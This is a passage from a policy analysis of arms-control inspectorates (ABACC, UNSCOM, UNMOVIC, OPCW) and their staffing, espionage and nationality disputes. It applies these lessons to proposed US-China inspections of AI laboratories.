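ABACC inspectors have never had to work while the two governments were hostile to each other. The countries had signed their nuclear cooperation agreement more than a decade before inspectors first crossed the border, and their experts had already toured each other's secret plants. Marzo said he had never felt pressure to reach a particular conclusion, but he did not know what would happen if relations went bad. Some of ABACC's access had no basis in the treaty. Its inspectors visited an abandoned Argentine plant for extracting plutonium, for example, because Argentina agreed to it. The United States and China have only just begun to talk about AI and could not count on such voluntary access.

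Argentina and Brazil also gave up less than the United States and China would. Each promised not to build nuclear weapons, which neither had, and both wanted to convince the rest of the world that they were serious. The United States and China would be limiting work that their companies are already doing and that both governments consider important to their military strength. They would probably want an exception like the one for submarines. That exception would be riskier for AI, because a country could train a forbidden model in a military data centre that inspectors could count but not enter, then switch the chips to permitted work before the next visit.

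The technical secrets also differ in how quickly a rival could use them. An Argentine inspector who remembered the shape of a Brazilian centrifuge would still have needed special materials, precise machine tools and years of testing to build a working one. American and Chinese AI laboratories build broadly similar models on similar hardware, so either could almost immediately use a training method that an inspector remembered from the other.

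Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear industries were small and mostly state-owned, and they hardly competed for the same customers. But if an engineer from an American AI company spent two weeks inspecting a Chinese rival and then went back to work, the Chinese company would have to assume that her employer would benefit, however honest she was. Part-time inspectors would therefore be a poor choice for examining training code.

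The way ABACC's headquarters is organised would be easier to copy. An American and a Chinese officer could share each department, take turns in the top post, and plan surprise inspections of each other's country without telling their counterpart the date. Their inspectors would still need the host's consent to enter, but neither government could outvote the other to stop a visit.

A second inspectorate would be harder to arrange for AI, because no international body yet has experience with AI comparable to the IAEA's with nuclear safeguards. The United States and China might decide they did not need one if they wanted only to reassure each other. But if they asked other countries to accept the same limits, those countries would think it was needed, because they would otherwise have no way of knowing whether the United States and China had agreed to ignore each other's violations.

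## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq: borrowed staff, spying and the reform of 1999

The United States and China have supervised an inspectorate together before, although it inspected a third country. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy these weapons, and left nuclear weapons to the IAEA. UNSCOM answered to the Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, and the UN Secretary-General had no control over its operations.

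UNSCOM could go anywhere in Iraq at any time, and Iraq had no right to object to an inspector. Iraq accepted these terms after losing a war, and few states would agree to them voluntarily.

### Inspectors on loan

UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments, according to the *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), the body that replaced it. Many came from defence ministries and weapons laboratories. Britain's defence ministry alone had supplied about 220 people by January 1999, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1999). The commissioners who advised UNSCOM could also be serving officials. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001) recalls serving as a commissioner for about three years while he held a senior post in the defence ministry of a permanent member of the Security Council.

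The large American and British contribution was intentional. Richard Clarke, a US official at the time, later wrote that his plans for UNSCOM included expert staff from the two countries, according to a summary of his memoir on the wiki SourceWatch.

Borrowing inspectors from governments had several advantages in 1991. The Council wanted inspectors in Iraq before the weapons disappeared, and governments could send officers much faster than the UN could recruit staff. The skills were also rare, since few people outside government service had handled a nerve-gas shell. The UN also paid no salaries for lent inspectors. Money remained a problem for UNSCOM, and the panel that reviewed its work in 1999 was still asking for a long-term, independent source of funding.

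During a mission, the inspectors had the legal protection of UN staff and were instructed to take no orders from any government, although most were on loan from one.

In November 1997, Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had taken over UNSCOM that year, told a press conference that it had 180 staff of 35 nationalities in New York, Baghdad and Bahrain (United Nations, 1997). Chileans made up 22%, Americans 14%, Britons 11%, New Zealanders 9%, Iraqis 6% and Australians 5%. These figures include bookkeepers and other support staff. In Iraq, six of some 40 inspectors were reportedly American, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

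The makeup of individual teams could differ greatly from that of the staff as a whole. In January 1998 Iraq alleged that a new team of 16 included nine Americans and five Britons. A member of the House of Lords put this claim to the British government (Hansard 1998). If Iraq was right, 14 of the 16 came from the two countries that would bomb it that December. The allegation is compatible with Butler's figures, because a country with a seventh of the staff can still fill most of the places on the most sensitive inspections. Butler pointed out that each country's share depended on whether one counted people, inspections or entries into Iraq. He refused to do the counting, which he called distasteful and contrary to the UN Charter.

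The 6% who were Iraqis, about eleven people, carried the opposite risk, that the government under inspection would put pressure on them. When a journalist asked Butler whether they were under tremendous pressure, he replied that he did not want to call attention to them or cause them trouble.

### Six Americans, November 1997

On 29 October 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote to the Security Council that from one o'clock the next morning Iraq would work with UNSCOM only if no American took part in its activities inside the country. A UN plane from Bahrain landed two hours after that deadline, and Iraqi officials refused entry to three Americans on board. They turned away two more on 2 November. The same day Iraq demanded an end to flights by the U-2, an American reconnaissance aircraft that photographed sites for UNSCOM. Iraq said the plane was spying to prepare for an American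 attack.

Butler sent out mixed teams as usual. Every day from 3 to 7 November the Iraqis stopped American inspectors at the sites, and the inspections did not go ahead. Meanwhile Iraq moved equipment that UNSCOM had been monitoring, and someone covered or tampered with UNSCOM's cameras. Butler said two missing fermenters could produce significant quantities of a biological weapon within a week, though he did not claim that Iraq was using them for that.

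The Council, including Russia and China, voted unanimously on 12 November to condemn Iraq and ban the responsible officials from travelling (United Nations, 1997). The next day Iraq ordered the Americans out, and six inspectors drove to Jordan (Los Angeles Times, *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out*). Butler could have carried on with the rest, but he refused to accept what he called an "illegal separation of nationalities" and withdrew nearly everyone.

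Iraq's expulsion of six inspectors led to the departure of almost all the inspectors in the country. About 72 people were due to leave on the UN plane, and nine were to stay to look after the Baghdad office, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Briefing* (1997). Butler would not reveal the nationalities of the nine because he was arguing that nationality was irrelevant.

A week later Iraq agreed to take everyone back, including the Americans. At Iraq's urging, the Council then began discussing UNSCOM's composition, including how many Americans it should have. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, told the Inter Press Service that he found this "gratifying from all perspectives".

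### May a state exclude a whole nationality?

In 1997, Security Council members objected to Iraq's exclusion of American inspectors. Portugal's delegate called it intolerable. Poland's delegate called it discrimination, two years after North Korea had forced Polish inspectors out of the Korean commission. Their legal case was strong, because the Council had imposed the inspections and Iraq had no right to refuse inspectors like the one Iran has used against the IAEA. There was also the practical objection that the exclusion was already spreading beyond Americans. Iraq's list of "Americans" to expel included people from Britain, Canada and Denmark.

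Butler defended the principle by saying that if he replaced all his staff with honest scientists of other nationalities and gave them the same data, they would reach the same conclusions. This is a good reply to the concern that Americans would exaggerate what they found, but a poor one to a host's fear of what they would pass on. Iraq had told the Council that it expected an American attack, and thirteen months later the United States and Britain bombed the country.

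Butler could say that inspectors served the UN and that their passports did not matter, but this principle was harder to defend because UNSCOM depended on borrowed staff and national governments paid many of its inspectors. He also agreed with a journalist who suggested that the work would be impossible without Americans.

Withdrawing the whole team is a useful response to a host that needs the inspections. Iraq needed them to some extent, because the Council would not lift economic sanctions until UNSCOM was satisfied. But the withdrawal also left Iraq without inspectors for longer, which would have suited a government with something to hide. The threat of withdrawal would carry more weight under reciprocal inspections like those in the missile treaties.

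### What Washington did with the inspections

UNSCOM needed intelligence from governments to help it decide where to look, because Iraq had hidden weapons and documents. The Security Council had asked its members to help. The scandal of 1999 was about the intelligence that the United States collected through UNSCOM in return.

By then inspections had ended. Iraq had stopped them in August 1998 and the routine monitoring of factories in October. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the bombing. On 6 January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's search for concealed weapons to learn about the services that protected Saddam Hussein. They also reported that this information had helped the United States choose targets in December, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

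American officials admitted part of this almost at once. They confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, the United States had supplied aerial photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to eavesdrop on its security services. They also acknowledged that Washington had received intelligence from the inspectors' work, but called it a by-product (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, reportedly received the intercepted material about banned weapons, and the United States kept the rest. The officials blamed Iraq for this, because the same organisations guarded both the weapons and the regime.

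They denied that Washington and UNSCOM had worked together on this as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. This denial did not address whether the information helped to select targets.

Scott Ritter, an American who had resigned as an inspector in August 1998, went further, saying that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping that year and that UNSCOM had received no briefings on the results by the time he left. Butler denied handing over control, according to a *Boston Globe* article reposted by the Global Policy Forum. In February 1999 Ritter added that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Ritter was a former Marine officer who, like a Russian colleague, had come to UNSCOM from the inspections of American and Soviet missiles. He knew the operation from inside, but he had left in anger at American policy, and his account needs support from other sources.

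The most serious allegation came in March, when Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that for three years American intelligence had, without UNSCOM's knowledge, placed agents and equipment in its teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. He cited US government employees and classified documents. This operation was separate from the eavesdropping that officials had already admitted, and UNSCOM neither authorised it nor benefited from it.

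The US government never gave a direct answer. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did had been to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had acted without telling UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. His statement and Gellman's report can't both be right. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported that Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation. Their denials are consistent with Gellman's account, but they would have had good reason to deny knowing of it even if they did.

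The claim about agents has some further support. The *New York Times* had reported on 7 January that unnamed US officials said American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams, a passage Solomon quotes in *War and Forgetfulness*. Annan's own view is less clear. The *Post* had first claimed, citing people close to him, that he thought the evidence convincing. His spokesman replied the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), that he had "only rumours".

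American officials acknowledged that Washington gained intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM's work. Some of the Americans on the teams were probably intelligence officers, though this is less firmly established. It is still disputed how much UNSCOM's leaders knew and whether the information guided the bombing.

Even what officials admitted would alarm a host country. UNSCOM had asked for help that only a government could give, and the government that provided it decided what to share, so UNSCOM could not assess whatever was withheld. Borrowing staff made withholding easier, because a lent technician could answer both to UNSCOM and to the government that paid him. An AI inspectorate that borrowed testing tools, and the engineers to run them, from an American or Chinese agency would run the same risk.

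### A UN payroll

In January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel, chaired by Brazil's ambassador to the UN, Celso Amorim, to work out how inspections in Iraq could resume. Of its 20 members, 14 came from UNSCOM or the IAEA and were unlikely to condemn their own work. The panel's report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), credits the inspectors with eliminating the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes, but it also recommends renovating UNSCOM to give it "a clear United Nations identity". The UN would employ inspectors directly wherever possible and limit its use of people whom governments lent free of charge. Everyone would sign an enforceable agreement. Governments would pass intelligence to the inspectors, who would not pass any back.

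On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284, with China, Russia, France and Malaysia abstaining. It replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the IAEA for sixteen years, became its head and drew up its staffing plan.

Under that plan most staff were international civil servants. Extra specialists were kept on a roster and received UN contracts when UNMOVIC called them in. UNMOVIC could accept experts provided free by governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. UNSCOM's remaining staff had to compete with other applicants for the new posts. Salaries came from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, so UNMOVIC did not need governments to pay its inspectors.

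Everyone on the roster first had to go through UNMOVIC's own training, which covered weapons, civilian industry, safety, national sensitivities and how to handle a confrontation. Only Blix and one office received intelligence from governments. The head of that office could ask governments to clarify a report and tell them what would be useful, but could pass sensitive material only to Blix and people Blix named. The plan required strict confidentiality but did not provide for security investigations of staff.

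Britain's defence ministry sent its own staff to UNSCOM. UNMOVIC, by contrast, had no duty to tell the British government whom it hired, and in October 2002 a minister told Parliament that "as far as we are aware" seven Britons were working there full-time (Hansard, 2002).

A UN contract removes a government's formal control over an inspector, but an intelligence service can still recruit that person secretly. The contract may even make a spy harder to spot, because a seconded officer's employer is known. When inspectors returned to Baghdad, Blix said he could not rule out spies on his team and would order any off it, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

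UNMOVIC had a much wider mix of nationalities than UNSCOM, based on a comparison of UNSCOM's figures with those in UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

| | UNSCOM, autumn 1997 | UNMOVIC, end of February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed most staff | Governments | The UN |
| Staff counted | 180, in all offices | 202, in Iraq only |
| Nationalities among them | 35 | 60 |
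| Inspectors in Iraq | About 40 | 84 |

UNMOVIC also had 75 professionals of 30 nationalities at its New York headquarters and had trained 380 people of 55 nationalities. The report does not give each country's share, so these totals do not show whether Americans and Britons still filled the most sensitive posts.

### Did independence cost too much?

The reform led to a loss of experience. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had gone. Some would have left anyway, because no inspections were taking place, but the new contracts gave the others no guarantee of a job. An inspector who had spent years following one Iraqi official's contradictory statements could not pass on everything he or she had learned in a training course. UNMOVIC partly made up for this by hiring some of the old staff and inheriting UNSCOM's archive.

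UNMOVIC also still depended on governments for things it could not buy. American and French crews flew its reconnaissance aircraft, and about a dozen countries had supplied potentially useful intelligence by February 2003. In March, Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors, in a speech reproduced by Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world.

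Governments may have given Blix few good tips partly because they had become less willing to share secrets with an inspectorate they did not staff. But after the war an American-led search, which Duelfer eventually headed, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles years earlier, so governments had no stockpiles to direct him to. The lack of good tips is therefore weak evidence that the reform reduced intelligence sharing.

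UNMOVIC's technical work was sound. Between November 2002 and the end of February 2003 it carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known in advance. To judge whether two new Iraqi missiles broke the range limit, it called in experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States. UNMOVIC then ruled one of them, the Al Samoud 2, illegal and ordered Iraq to destroy it. American and Chinese specialists thus assessed the same weapon data for an international inspectorate, though neither country's own secrets were at stake.

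The reform did much less to get inspectors into Iraq. Aziz refused to admit them in April 2000, within days of the Council approving Blix's plan, even though the plan's staffing rules answered many of Iraq's old complaints. Iraq let them in only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Either Iraq's main objection had never been to the Americans on UNSCOM's staff, or the change had come too late to restore its trust.

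UNMOVIC's independence also did not persuade Washington to wait for its conclusions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the inspections lasted 16 weeks and their results did not convince most of the Council that war was necessary, but the United States and Britain attacked anyway. UNMOVIC had flown its staff out the day before. It never resumed inspections, and the Council closed it in 2007.

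UNMOVIC's sixteen weeks of inspections were too short to show whether putting inspectors on the UN payroll kept spies out. If Gellman was right, American agents worked inside UNSCOM for three years before anyone reported it, so the absence of a similar scandal at UNMOVIC by March 2003 proves little. Iraq was also cooperating under threat of invasion, which left it little room to test the new rules by again refusing inspectors of a particular nationality.

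## The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons: a permanent staff from many states

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has conducted inspections with its own employees since 1997. Its record therefore provides far more evidence than UNMOVIC's of how a multinational inspection staff fares when governments distrust each other.

The OPCW enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires its 193 member states to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have. Its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their stockpiles, and they still visit ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making new weapons. The United States, China and Russia are all members, so American and Chinese companies already admit international inspectors to commercial sites. Some of the 2025 and 2026 proposals for an AI inspectorate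 use the OPCW as a model.

### Who may be an inspector

Under Article VIII of the Convention, the main hiring criteria are efficiency, competence and integrity, much as at the IAEA, and staff should be recruited from as wide a geographical spread as possible. The Director-General appoints the staff as international civil servants, and governments promise not to try to influence them.

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows only citizens of member states to serve on the OPCW's staff. With 193 members, this excludes almost nobody, but in a treaty between the United States and China alone it would exclude everyone except Americans and Chinese. A two-country AI agreement modelled on Article VIII would have to change this rule to allow staff from other countries, such as Norway or Brazil.

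A government that has promised not to influence the staff may still be able to remove the person who directs the inspectors. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the members to dismiss the first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, early in his second term. The United States complained of bad management. Bustani said it wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors to Baghdad and complicated the case for war. An international labour tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not return to the post.

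CBRNE Central's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a directory entry from when the OPCW had 190 members, lists nearly 200 inspectors among about 500 staff. It gives no breakdown by nationality, so it does not show how many were American, Chinese or Russian. The number of inspectors has probably fallen since, because the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023 and inspectors no longer have to monitor that work.

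Inspectors can normally stay for only seven years. The members wanted people with recent technical experience, and wanted to share out the posts rather than leave them with the first people hired. An inspectorate of 200 with this limit must replace about 29 people a year. Recent experience would matter even more in AI, since an engineer who left the industry in 2019 would have missed most of the methods an inspector now needs to recognise.

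The time limit also means that every inspector will soon be looking for another job. An American or Chinese engineer would expect to go home to a company or a government agency, and might hesitate to write a report that embarrassed it. The limit therefore recreates some of the problems of secondment, even when the organisation pays the salary.

Departing inspectors also take their knowledge with them. The Convention has an annex on protecting confidential information, which is as legally binding as the main text, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Under this annex, staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If a leak is serious, the Director-General can lift the staff member's immunity so that a national court can try them. Five years might be long enough to protect many AI secrets, because few training methods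 stay valuable that long.

The confidentiality annex also addresses a gap in the IAEA's rules, which let a host keep an inspector out of the country but not away from the files at headquarters. The OPCW must notify a government at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that government's territory. The annex gives the government no explicit right to block the clearance. But under a similar rule, China would at least know which Americans at headquarters could read about its data centres, and could complain before they did.

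### How a government refuses an inspector

The OPCW sends every member state a list of the people it proposes as inspectors, with their nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a government has 30 days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it, and it need not give a reason. Anyone it does not refuse in that time counts as accepted, and the government must give them a multiple-entry visa valid for at least two years.

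A government may later object to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the host may not remove anyone named on the team. These rules prevent a host from removing a specialist once it learns of a visit, but it can still do so when no inspection is imminent, as Iran did with the IAEA's enrichment experts.

Each government must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them. If refusals leave too few or otherwise hamper the work, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council of 41 member states. Like the IAEA's rules, the annex does not require governments to accept a minimum number of inspectors with any particular skill, so the Council would have to decide whether a government hampered the work by refusing the few inspectors who know most about nerve agents.

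On site, the inspectors choose what to examine. They may send coded messages to headquarters and interview employees with the host's officials present. The host can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the inspectors put the question in writing, and the report can record any refusal to answer. AI inspectors would need a similar procedure, because a question about one training run can easily become a question about the company's next model.

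### When one member accuses another

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, but the OPCW still prepares for one. An OPCW document (2025) describes a Situation Centre that can support field teams around the clock, including during challenge inspections.

The Convention bars citizens of both the accusing state and the inspected state from the team, so if the United States accused China, no American or Chinese citizen could serve on it.

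Washington could, however, ask to send an observer, either an American or a citizen of another member state. The host should normally accept the proposed observer but can refuse, and the final report would then record the refusal. The observer may follow the inspection as far as the host allows, hear what the team finds, and stay in touch with her embassy. She may also suggest what the team should look at, but the team may ignore her suggestions. She has almost the same diplomatic protection as the inspectors, so a host that caught her spying could not put her on trial unless the Director-General lifted her immunity.

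This is a good compromise for a chemical plant, because the accusing state gets a witness it trusts and the host gets a report written by people with no stake in the accusation. It would work less well in an AI laboratory, where an observer who watches an inspector read training code learns as much as the inspector does. The host would probably keep the observer out of the room, and the accusing state would then have to rely on the team's account.

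The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bars citizens of the accusing and inspected states from inspection teams. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tested the rule in a real inspection. The ban would apply to every on-site inspection under the treaty, because these are allowed only when a member suspects a nuclear explosion. OPCW inspectors also make routine visits, and the designation rules contain no such ban for these, so an American inspector could visit a Chinese chemical factory unless China had refused her.

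If the United States and China had a bilateral AI agreement, one of them would be the accuser and the other the host in every challenge inspection. The exclusion rule would bar all Americans and Chinese from the inspections that demand the most skill. The inspectorate would need a reserve of third-country nationals who could judge training code, and would have to keep them in practice in years without accusations.

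### What American law adds

Congress passed its own rules for OPCW inspectors in 1998. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, when the President decides whether to refuse an inspector, he must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has taken part in terrorism, has done something that would be a serious crime in the United States, or would endanger "the national security or economic well-being of the United States". He may also object on other grounds, and no court can review his decision.

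The 1998 law focuses on the individual and does not exclude Russians or Chinese as such, unlike the later American law on IAEA inspectors, which excludes citizens of certain countries. But the last ground in the 1998 law is broad enough to cover almost anyone. A President who thought that Chinese chemists routinely passed trade secrets to Chinese companies could use it against each of them in turn.

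An FBI agent must accompany every OPCW visit in the United States, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Congress allowed up to $2 million to reimburse the FBI for this work over two years from November 1999. The law bars employees of federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining the visits, presumably because companies would cooperate less if an international inspection could lead to a domestic fine. AI companies might want similar protection from their own regulators.

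The law also lets the owner of a plant refuse consent, in which case the government needs a warrant. Another section lets the President refuse an inspection if he decides that it may threaten national security. The Convention, which the United States had helped negotiate, lets inspectors go almost anywhere and contains no such exception. Other governments would have reason to expect a similar exception if an AI agreement needed legislation from Congress.

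### Syria refuses one expert

The OPCW's worst dispute over an individual inspector was with Syria, where its staff had been working since the early years of the civil war. In 2013 the United Nations asked the OPCW for help investigating alleged chemical attacks. Uzumcu (2024), then Director-General, recalled in a speech that the team had a Swedish head, nine OPCW inspectors and three experts from the World Health Organization, all volunteers. Syria joined the Convention that October, and its declared chemical weapons left the country in 2014.

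OPCW experts doubted that Syria had declared everything. A Declaration Assessment Team travelled to Damascus repeatedly to discuss the gaps in the declaration with Syrian officials, and by early 2021 it had held 24 rounds of talks.

The OPCW proposed to start the next round on 18 May 2021. Syria did not answer until August, when it agreed to start in October. In September it refused a visa to one member of the team. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) records its reply that this expert had visited Syria many times over the past seven years and that Syria had no right to choose experts on the OPCW's behalf. The OPCW would not send the rest of the team without this expert. It instead invited Syrian officials to a short meeting in The Hague, while stressing that this could not replace work in Syria.

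The Convention lets any state refuse any inspector without giving a reason, but in September 2013 the UN Security Council ordered Syria to accept whatever personnel the OPCW or the United Nations designated. The order followed a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb the country. The OPCW's legal position presumably rested on that order. Syria used its control of visas to block inspectors despite it.

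Syria also used visas to obstruct the OPCW's small office in Damascus. Twice in 2021 it did not answer requests for a new officer's visa, and for weeks at a time the office had only support staff.

According to a United Nations account of a Security Council briefing, the excluded person was the team's lead technical expert, and Syria's foreign minister made the expert's absence a condition for the next round of talks. The two sides exchanged letters instead, although the minister conceded that letters were no substitute for talks. None of the correspondence that the OPCW reported concerned nationality. Syria most likely refused the expert because they knew its programme too well.

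The talks resumed on 30 October 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years. The United Nations' *‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist in Syria’s Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents* quotes a UN official saying that all the required experts had gone to Damascus, but he did not say whether they included the expert Syria had refused. Albania's delegate said 20 of 24 issues were still unresolved.

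By keeping the whole team at home, the OPCW avoided showing Syria that it could remove whoever asked the best questions. But Syria probably did not mind the delay. In April 2023 the OPCW sent a reduced team, which took samples at two sites. The analysis showed signs of several chemical warfare agents that Syria had not declared. That an incomplete team found something important in one short visit suggests that an earlier compromise might have been worth the risk of encouraging Syria to exclude inspectors.

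The seven-year limit helps the host in such a dispute. Two and a half years is more than a third of the time an inspector can normally serve. A state that dislikes an expert can wait for the contract to run out. In Syria's case, the OPCW then has to send somebody who has never met the Syrian officials or heard their earlier explanations. An AI inspectorate with a similar limit could leave out of the count any time during which a host keeps an inspector out.

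The questions about Syria's declaration were still unresolved when its government fell in December 2024. The Director-General visited Damascus two months later to start again with the new authorities, and UN Geneva (2025) reported that his plan began with an inventory of sites.

### Russia and the passports at the door

Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, objected to the nationality of another group of investigators, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission. The mission determined whether chemical weapons had been used in alleged attacks, but did not identify who had used them. On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. That month Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called it "a strange coincidence" that British citizens headed both of the mission's groups, according to a story from the Russian broadcaster RT preserved by News Sniffer. His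 deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, asked for a balanced team, according to Interfax's *OPCW mission in Syria shouldn't serve anyone's geopolitical interests* (2017).

Russia also criticised the investigators' methods. In July its ambassador to the OPCW complained that they had visited neither Khan Shaykhun nor the airbase where the sarin was supposedly stored, and did not mention nationality (Shulgin (2017), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). He later added that the mission had accepted samples that other people had already handled. The same criticism could have been made of a mission of any nationality.

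Shulgin (2017) set out the argument about nationality most fully in a second statement, in November. He claimed that almost all of the mission's experts came from countries whose governments were hostile to Syria's. He said he respected them as professionals, but that they were probably also patriots and probably could not stay impartial. By his account, the OPCW had answered that its staff leave their passports at the door. He replied that it could then invite Russians and Iranians, who would leave theirs there too.

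Shulgin had a good debating point, because if nationality was a reason to leave Russians out, it was also a reason not to choose two British team leaders. Britain had called for the Syrian president to go. But Russia and Iran had forces in Syria fighting for the government under suspicion, so adding their citizens would have created a worse conflict of interest. It would have been more consistent to exclude the citizens of every government with a large stake in the war.

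The next team came close to that. In November 2017 Russia had used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation that could name the culprits. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name them itself. By then, the Director-General recalled in an OPCW document (2025), several investigations had confirmed the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Santiago Oñate, a Mexican lawyer, led the new Investigation and Identification Team.

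The OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team Established by Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2019) lists the countries the team's personnel came from: Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Ireland, Italy, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Serbia, South Africa and South Korea. None was a permanent member of the Security Council. The document attributes the selection to the usual rules on merit and geography, and does not describe the absence of permanent members as a policy.

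Syria refused Oñate a visa anyway because it did not recognise the team, according to al-bab's *Syria refuses visa for chemical weapons investigation chief* (2019). Russia would not let the team see its confidential information, partly because the OPCW had agreed to share evidence with a UN body that was preparing criminal cases. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Alexander V. Shulgin* (2019), Shulgin also complained that most of the team came from countries "not exactly known for their love of the Syrian Government".

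He had some grounds for this. Seven of the thirteen countries belonged to NATO or the European Union, and the list does not show how many people came from each country. But his main objection was that the OPCW had no authority to name culprits, and choosing people of other nationalities would not have answered it.

The most damaging criticism came from inside the organisation. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in the town of Douma, and suggested that two gas cylinders had fallen from the air. Russia and Syria disputed this, and the OPCW, unusually, published a reply, according to al-bab's *OPCW replies to Russian and Syrian critiques of its Douma report* (2019). Then someone leaked an internal assessment in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, challenged the account of the cylinders.

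The OPCW stood by its report, and an inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality. In 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. But the dissent had given Russia a much stronger argument than any list of inspectors' nationalities. An AI inspectorate's experts would disagree too, and the inspectorate would do better to publish a dissenting opinion with its report than to have a rival government publish it later.

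### Did mixed teams make the findings harder to dismiss?

The investigators' nationalities made no visible difference to Russia or Syria, which had each made up their minds about the accusation before considering who was making it. Russia dismissed the mission under British leaders in 2017, and two years later it dismissed the team with no American, British or French members.

Other governments were more willing to accept the inspectors' findings. In April 2020 the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored them. When Syria did not comply, the full membership voted in April 2021 to suspend some of its rights, including its vote. The OPCW could do this because no member has a veto, whereas the evenly divided Korean commission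 never reached the point of imposing a penalty.

The team's mix of nationalities may have helped to win those votes, since it is harder to accuse Kenyans and South Koreans of serving London than to accuse the British. But it did not guarantee them. Laos abstained from approving an OPCW annual report that mentioned the team because it considered the team outside the Convention, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Brazil had a citizen on the team in 2019, but in late 2023 it abstained on a further measure against Syria and spoke of a "crisis of credibility" at the organisation. It objected more to the measure and the OPCW's powers than to the evidence.

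The OPCW could act on its findings over Russia's objections because there were enough other members to convince. An inspectorate that answered only to the United States and China would have no other members to convince. If its inspectors reported a violation in a Chinese data centre, the finding would matter only if China accepted it or the United States was prepared to act on it, and a Kenyan inspector's signature on the report would do little to make either more likely.

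## Proposals for AI inspectors, 2025 and 2026

Two of the main proposals for AI inspectors would place American and Chinese inspectors in each other's AI companies, with no outsider able to overrule either government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a full draft treaty that would stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme called whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors could read nearly everything a company writes down.

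Andersson Sundén and colleagues, at Uppsala, want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. The Oxford study by Harack and colleagues is mainly about hardware, but it also describes "assessors", who would examine code and models inside a tightly controlled facility.

| | Whose nationals | Who employs them | What they see | Checks on inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese at each monitored training run | Apparently their own governments | Training code and data | Both sides approve the team for a challenge inspection |
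| AI Frontiers | American and Chinese | Not specified | Code, messages, logs, chip use, buildings | None described |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Not specified | A new international organisation | Remote monitoring data, then particular sites | Left for later work |
| Harack and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Whatever the inspected state agrees to show | Job bans or isolation afterwards |

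### Two signatures for every training run

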